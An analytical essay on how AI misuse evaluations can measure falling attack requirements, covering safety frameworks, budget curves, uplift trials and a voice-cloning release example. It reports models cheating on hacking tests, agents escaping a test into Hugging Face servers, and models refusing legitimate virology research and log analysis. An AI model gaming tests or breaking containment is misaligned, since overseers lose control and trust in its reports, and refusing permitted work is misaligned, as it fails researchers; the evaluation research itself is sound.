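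The marginal argument is stronger when the alternative is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, which nobody can take back, than when it is another company's hosted model, whose safeguards that company could still strengthen. Two companies that each point to the other's product can both be correct that acting alone would achieve almost nothing, even though acting together would achieve a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice that researchers ask what decision the whole field should make therefore applies to companies too.

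Google DeepMind uses both baselines. It defines its thresholds against a world without generative AI, but may consider other public models when deciding whether to release a model that has reached a threshold. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the marginal risk likely to be low. Weak safeguards at some companies can therefore lower the standard for others.

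GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In 2026, the company changed its policy to separate what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

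The policy puts some limits on this argument. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. When marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. These rules make it harder to overlook a small increase in risk, but they don't cap the total risk that many small increases can add.

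### Harm that crosses no threshold

xAI, whose chatbot Grok filled X with sexualised images of women, is one of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares. But the thresholds in these frameworks concern capabilities that would pose severe risks, and hardly anyone would classify a bikini picture with a pandemic.

OpenAI is the most explicit about which dangers its framework covers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Victims reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI for 2025, and a hundredfold increase would still fall below the dollar threshold.

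OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it didn't meet the criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing because the first version had a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Google DeepMind has kept an exploratory threshold for manipulation, but it is for models that systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, a capability that a criminal doesn't need in order to clone a daughter's voice.

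The developers have reasons for concentrating on catastrophes. Google DeepMind (2025) says it wants to address risks in proportion to their severity, and Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, leaving other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. A good argument for this focus is that people can learn from a wave of fraud and adapt, while a pandemic may not leave time for a second attempt. A framework that covered every misuse might also get less attention from the executives who have to follow it.

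Still, the break-even rule gives total harm as h × ΔM, and these frameworks select almost entirely by h, the severity per incident. A capability that requires little data, compute or skill can do great harm through a large ΔM, and the evidence for this is better than in biology because people have already been harmed. Usage policies forbid much of this conduct, but they lack the useful part of a threshold, a level agreed in advance at which the company has to do more.

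Defenders get a little more attention. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of protection against theft for models that reach its biology and hacking thresholds, but for different reasons. For biology, the reason is that some threats are hard to defend against, so a stolen model could do great damage. For hacking, it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help, and argues that stricter security wouldn't be worth the harm to innovation.

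AI companies weigh the benefits to legitimate users mostly in a final judgement. Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but no threshold depends on how many legitimate users a model helps or a safeguard obstructs. Those numbers can be large. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. If Anthropic was right that this was safe, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Fable still refused dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, even for researchers who study viruses to prevent disease.

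## How a misuse evaluation can measure falling requirements

The cost of an attack can fall tenfold without a model crossing any company's misuse threshold, because the thresholds don't specify a cost. To detect such a fall, an evaluator has to measure what an attack requires as well as whether a model can help with it. This takes six steps, most of which researchers tried in 2025 and 2026, though usually only one or two at a time.

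### 1. Name the barrier and the people it stops

The evaluator starts by writing down which requirement keeps misusers out now, and which misusers it keeps out. For voice cloning, the need for a long recording used to stop strangers but not the target's close relatives. Without this information, a result is hard to interpret, because a model that saves an expert an afternoon could get the same test score as one that replaces years of training.

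*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, provides a form for describing a misuser. The form has four or five levels each for skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and those for time from under a day to over six months. A small extremist cell might have little money but plenty of knowledge and time. Zhang wants evaluators to fill in the form before testing, as medical researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial. The form has no separate line for data, so an evaluator of voice cloning would have to add one.

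One objection is that organisations worry about different attackers and shouldn't have to share a framework. Zhang replies that the form lets everyone see where they disagree, without making them agree. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post on the Active Site trial, objects instead that trials with novices miss what AI does for experts. It suggests giving each expert similar tasks with and without AI, since experts differ too much to compare with one another. This design is better when the people of concern already have the skill but lack something else, such as time.

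This step has gone wrong if the evaluator can't describe anyone who would fail without the model and succeed with it.

### 2. Measure success at several budgets

Testing a model with only a large amount of an input, such as compute, shows what is possible but not who has enough of that input to do it. Testing with several amounts gives a requirement curve, S(x), the share of attempts that succeed with an amount x of the input. Comparing the old and new models' curves shows two effects. The access effect is how far the requirement has fallen, measured by the drop in the smallest x that reaches a fixed success rate, such as 50 percent. The performance effect is how much better people with the same inputs now do, measured by the change in S(x) at a fixed x.

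In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) drew such curves for spending. They gave AI agents 39 hacking challenges and 31 questions about a recorded intrusion, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and calculated how the agents would have scored with a limit of 80 cents.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 94% | 74% | 81% |
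| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 86% | 73% | 73% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack improves with spending in a way that defence doesn't. Two of these models fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.5 doesn't, perhaps because it had already solved nearly all the hacking challenges for under 80 cents. The defence scores are less reliable, because the intrusion data are old and public, and GPT-5.5 earned 55 percent of the points without access to them.

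The 80-cent scores come from the finished runs and count a success only if the agent had spent no more than 80 cents. This costs little but may understate what an agent can achieve on a tight budget, since an agent that knew its limit might have worked differently. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) used a more expensive method for legitimate work, running the same accounting tasks separately at $1, $5, $10 and $50 and telling the models the limit.

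If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluator hasn't found the limit and a richer attacker will get better results than the evaluator did, but if it is flat, more money won't help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model gained almost nothing on hacking challenges from a much larger budget, possibly because it used the budget unproductively.

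Time, data and skill each need their own curve. Four inputs at five levels each make 625 combinations, so the evaluator should test only the combinations that fit the people named at the start.

Skill is the hardest input to vary because doing so requires trials with human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials. They include using the same model version throughout and checking that the group without AI isn't secretly using it. They also set a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This requires about 70 percent more participants, by the formula used earlier for the Active Site trial.

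Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their pilot that uplift studies shouldn't seek statistical power. In their view, regulators and developers don't yet need a single yes-or-no answer, so researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions help identify what holds people back, but a decision that depends on how many people succeed needs an estimate with a margin of error.

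### 3. Test the whole chain and find what still stops people

Suppose an attack has three steps, which succeed 90, 20 and 80 percent of the time, so about 14 percent of attempts succeed. To find the bottleneck, the evaluator can supply the result of one step at a time and see how many attempts succeed. Supplying the middle step raises the figure to 72 percent, but supplying the first raises it only to 16 percent, so a new model that made the first step effortless would barely raise the success rate.

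AISI tests models on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It plots how many steps a model completes against how much text the model has processed. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that this curve can't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long operation. Giving the model the result of that step would help distinguish the two. If the model then got much further, it had probably lacked one particular skill.

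The user can also limit how well an AI performs. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. If the AI does better alone than with a novice, as the best model did on molecular biology questions in the study by SecureBio and Scale AI, the novice is lowering its performance. An agent that needs less from its user could then increase misuse without having any new knowledge.

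A common mistake is to end the evaluation before the step that criminals find hardest. For example, a test that ends when an agent has copied a company's data doesn't measure whether the thief could sell it. In biology, nobody should carry out every step, so evaluators have to use harmless substitutes and say which steps they left out.

### 4. Use an agent, and remove its refusals

An evaluation should give the attacker the best tools that real attackers will soon have. Aguirre and colleagues tested people using chatbots, and an agent surpassed their result within months. If anyone can download the model, or may be able to later, the evaluator should also test a version fine-tuned not to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

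Refusals can hide almost all of a model's ability. In Kassianik and colleagues' hacking challenges, Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9 percent at first and 87 percent after the researchers' account passed OpenAI's identity check. They caution that the check may not explain the whole increase, because they ran the tests on different dates and the service may also have changed. On the defensive questions, the same model's score fell from 91 to 79 percent. Still, an evaluator should report one result with safeguards, to show what an ordinary user can do, and one without, to show what someone could do after getting past the check or altering the weights.

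A model that people can download may still be hard to run. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. The evaluator should therefore include the cost of buying or renting hardware in the attacker's budget.

Agents also create a new way for a test to go wrong, because they can pass it by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of hacking tests used shortcuts or prohibited actions. Evaluators have to read the agents' records to decide which successes count. A success doesn't count if the agent found the answer in a file the testers left behind, but it probably should if the agent found an unexpected way into the network, because a criminal wouldn't follow the rules either.

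In July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards broke out of a test and into servers at Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test. An evaluator who removes a model's refusals therefore needs stronger containment than the test itself would require.

### 5. Give legitimate users and defenders the same test

Sperisen and colleagues point out that testing only attacks leaves out what AI does for defenders. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents both exploit and repair the same 209 publicly known software flaws.

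| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex seems to favour defenders, though the difference could be due to chance. It exploited fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 but repaired no more, so a defender would have no reason to prefer it. The evaluator should therefore report both the repair and attack scores, not just the difference between them. On five programs with flaws that had no published solutions, repair scores were higher on two and attack scores were higher on three.

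A repair that stops one attack may not stop another. In 92 of 524 tests where the original exploit no longer worked, a different exploit worked. Heldt and colleagues also let attacking agents read the defenders' changes and try again. The attackers won 115 of 117 rounds, although this includes rounds in which the repair broke the program.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, got a much better result for defenders. They ran the same attacks on practice networks with and without AI defenders. On two of the networks, the attacker captured every target without a defender and none against the most effective defence. On another that imitated a company's network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45 percent. Some of the authors work for companies that sell security products, so they have an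 interest in strong defenders.

The two studies probably differ so much because they gave the defenders different jobs. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study, defenders could change settings across a network and watch for intruders, while in Heldt and colleagues' they had to write a correct repair that the attacker could then study. An evaluator should choose the job that real defenders would have. AISI is now building tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. AISI staff have also used models for defence, finding and fixing several real configuration errors in a test copy of its research platform in two weeks.

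Defenders face a higher standard than attackers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers accept an attack if it works once in favourable conditions, but expect a defence to work almost everywhere. Part of this difference is justified, since an intruder needs only one way in. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors can't easily adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality, while attackers can use unreliable ones. A test is unfair to defenders if it gives them less time or money than attackers, and too generous if they can win by switching off the service they're meant to protect.

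It also matters how quickly defenders put a protection into use. Suppose that defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and attackers get an equivalent model at a rate of λ per year. In Commey's model, the chance that defenders finish first within a head start of τ years is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers take three months (λ = 4) and the head start is one year, P is 11 percent. A longer head start would barely raise P, but if defenders also took three months on average, P would be about 50 percent.

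The evaluator should measure both what legitimate users gain and how often safeguards hinder them. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in, they first tried hosted models, which refused to analyse the records containing real attack commands. They then switched to a model on their own computers. A test that used only harmless sample records would probably have missed this problem.

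### 6. Set a date for the next test and a margin until then

A requirement curve goes out of date as models get better and cheaper, so the evaluator needs a safety margin that lasts until the next test. If costs fall by a factor of g each year and the next test is T years away, an attacker with budget B will by then be able to buy what costs B × g^T today. *The Price of Progress* estimated that the price of a given performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, which is a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over six months. To find out what an attacker with $100 could do in six months, the evaluator should spend $220 to $320 now.

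An evaluation also needs a margin for growth in models' ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the new trend predicted. Starting from a model that can complete a two-hour task, the 4.7-month estimate predicts that models will manage tasks of nearly five hours six months later, while the November estimate predicts just over three.

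Some events should prompt a new test before the planned date. Commey lists new open weights from abroad, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to put promised protections in place. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) recommends running human trials every six months, separately from companies' release schedules, which are too hectic for long studies. Between trials, the evaluator can repeat the cheaper tests with agents.

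If a new model can do something at the next test that the evaluator had expected only later, the margin was too small. The evaluator should then shorten the interval between tests as well as update the result.

### A release decision from start to finish

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company hosts a voice-cloning tool that needs 30 minutes of audio and has a new version that needs ten seconds. The new version would bring 900 more legitimate users and between 20 and 200 more fraudsters. If the average new fraudster did less than 4.5 times (900/200) as much harm as the average new legitimate user gains, the company could release the new version without knowing more. If the ratio were above 45 (900/20), an unrestricted release would do net harm even with only 20 new fraudsters. The company estimates the ratio at 15, so the release would break even at 60 new fraudsters. Because 60 is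 between 20 and 200, the company needs a narrower estimate of the number of new fraudsters to decide.

The old requirement stopped fraudsters who were strangers to their targets. The evaluators think that 250 of them would try the new version. They measure how often each version produces a clone that fools a listener:

| Audio available | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2% | 70% |
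| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |

A test with 30 minutes of audio would have shown almost no change. But a convincing clone is only part of a fraud, and the evaluators don't know whether 8 or 80 percent of the 250 would get any money, so the range is 20 to 200.

To narrow the estimate, they stage the whole scam 100 times. Testers with an AI agent call volunteers who have agreed to receive a fake scam call sometime in the next few months, while bank staff look out for suspicious payments. The scam succeeds 40 times. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 30 to 50 percent, which means 76 to 124 new fraudsters. The whole range is above 60, so an unrestricted release would do net harm.

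The company could instead require the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, which it expects to stop 90 percent of the fraudsters and turn away 10 percent of the new legitimate users. Or it could restrict the new version to patients referred by speech clinics, which would help 150 people and, the company assumes, no fraudsters. The table shows benefit minus harm, in units of a new legitimate user's average gain.

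| Option | 20 fraudsters | 100 fraudsters | 200 fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +600 | −600 | −2,100 |
| Release with a consent check | +780 | +660 | +510 |
| Restrict to clinic patients | +150 | +150 | +150 |

The consent check is best in every column, so the company didn't need to stage the scams. It does need to know whether the check works. Consumer Reports' researchers easily got around one company's real-time recording, and a check that stopped only 30 percent of fraudsters would leave a net harm of 240 in the middle column. To do better than the clinics option even with 200 fraudsters, the check has to stop at least 78 percent of them. If skilled testers try to get past it 100 times and it stops 90 attempts, the confidence interval is about 84 to 96 percent. That is above the required 78 percent, so the company can release the new version with the check.

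The check only works because the company hosts the tool. If the company released the weights, fraudsters could remove the check, and the figures in the first row would apply. The company should test the check again after six months, or as soon as another tool can read a new sentence in a stolen voice quickly enough to pass it. It should also recalculate the figures if somebody releases an equally good open-weight tool, because fraudsters who fail the check could then use that tool instead.

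Commey compares similar options in a more detailed model and finds that hosted access, a head start for defenders, and open weights with or without safeguards are each best under some assumptions. Hosted access was best in 8 percent of cases when Commey assumed narrow ranges for the unknown quantities, and in 32 percent with wide ranges. These quantities therefore still need to be measured, even with a more detailed model. Who makes the decision also matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) notes that a company weighs its own cost of delay against defenders' welfare, so it may give defenders less time than would be best for society.

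### Limits of the procedure

The example assumes that 250 fraudsters want to use the tool, but a real evaluator would have little basis for such a number. If only 100 wanted to, a 40 percent success rate would mean 40 new fraudsters, and an unrestricted release would do more good than harm. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the number of attackers who need easy public access and the harm they would do. The evaluator can sometimes avoid the problem by finding an option that is best across the whole range of estimates, as the consent check was. This is much harder for pathogens, because a single attacker may be enough to make every option except restriction look bad.

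A published requirement curve can help misusers work out how much to spend, and a list of bottlenecks can show them what help to buy. Kassianik and colleagues could publish curves for named models with little risk because they used public practice challenges. Heldt and colleagues worked with flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so they published anonymised results and withheld the programs, exploits and repairs. Withholding these also keeps future models from learning the answers, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without permission. For the most dangerous capabilities, an evaluator could show the full curve only to vetted reviewers and tell the public whether the result was within the safety margin.

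Human trials are slow and expensive. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) attributes this to ethical approval, recruitment and measuring people's performance. It suggests using AI models trained to imitate people for quick screening, but not as a substitute for real participants. METR considers a shortage of talent, especially people who can organise a trial well, a bigger obstacle than money. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies, and they report that shared task libraries are one emerging solution. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, proposes having engineers try about 50 tasks, with new tasks every few months, and estimates the cost at about $10,000 per model.

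That price is realistic for work on a computer but not for eight weeks in a laboratory. Evaluators can save money by testing agents first. If an agent completes the whole attack alone, a human trial would add little. If it fails at a step that a person would have to do by hand, a trial of that step is worth paying for.
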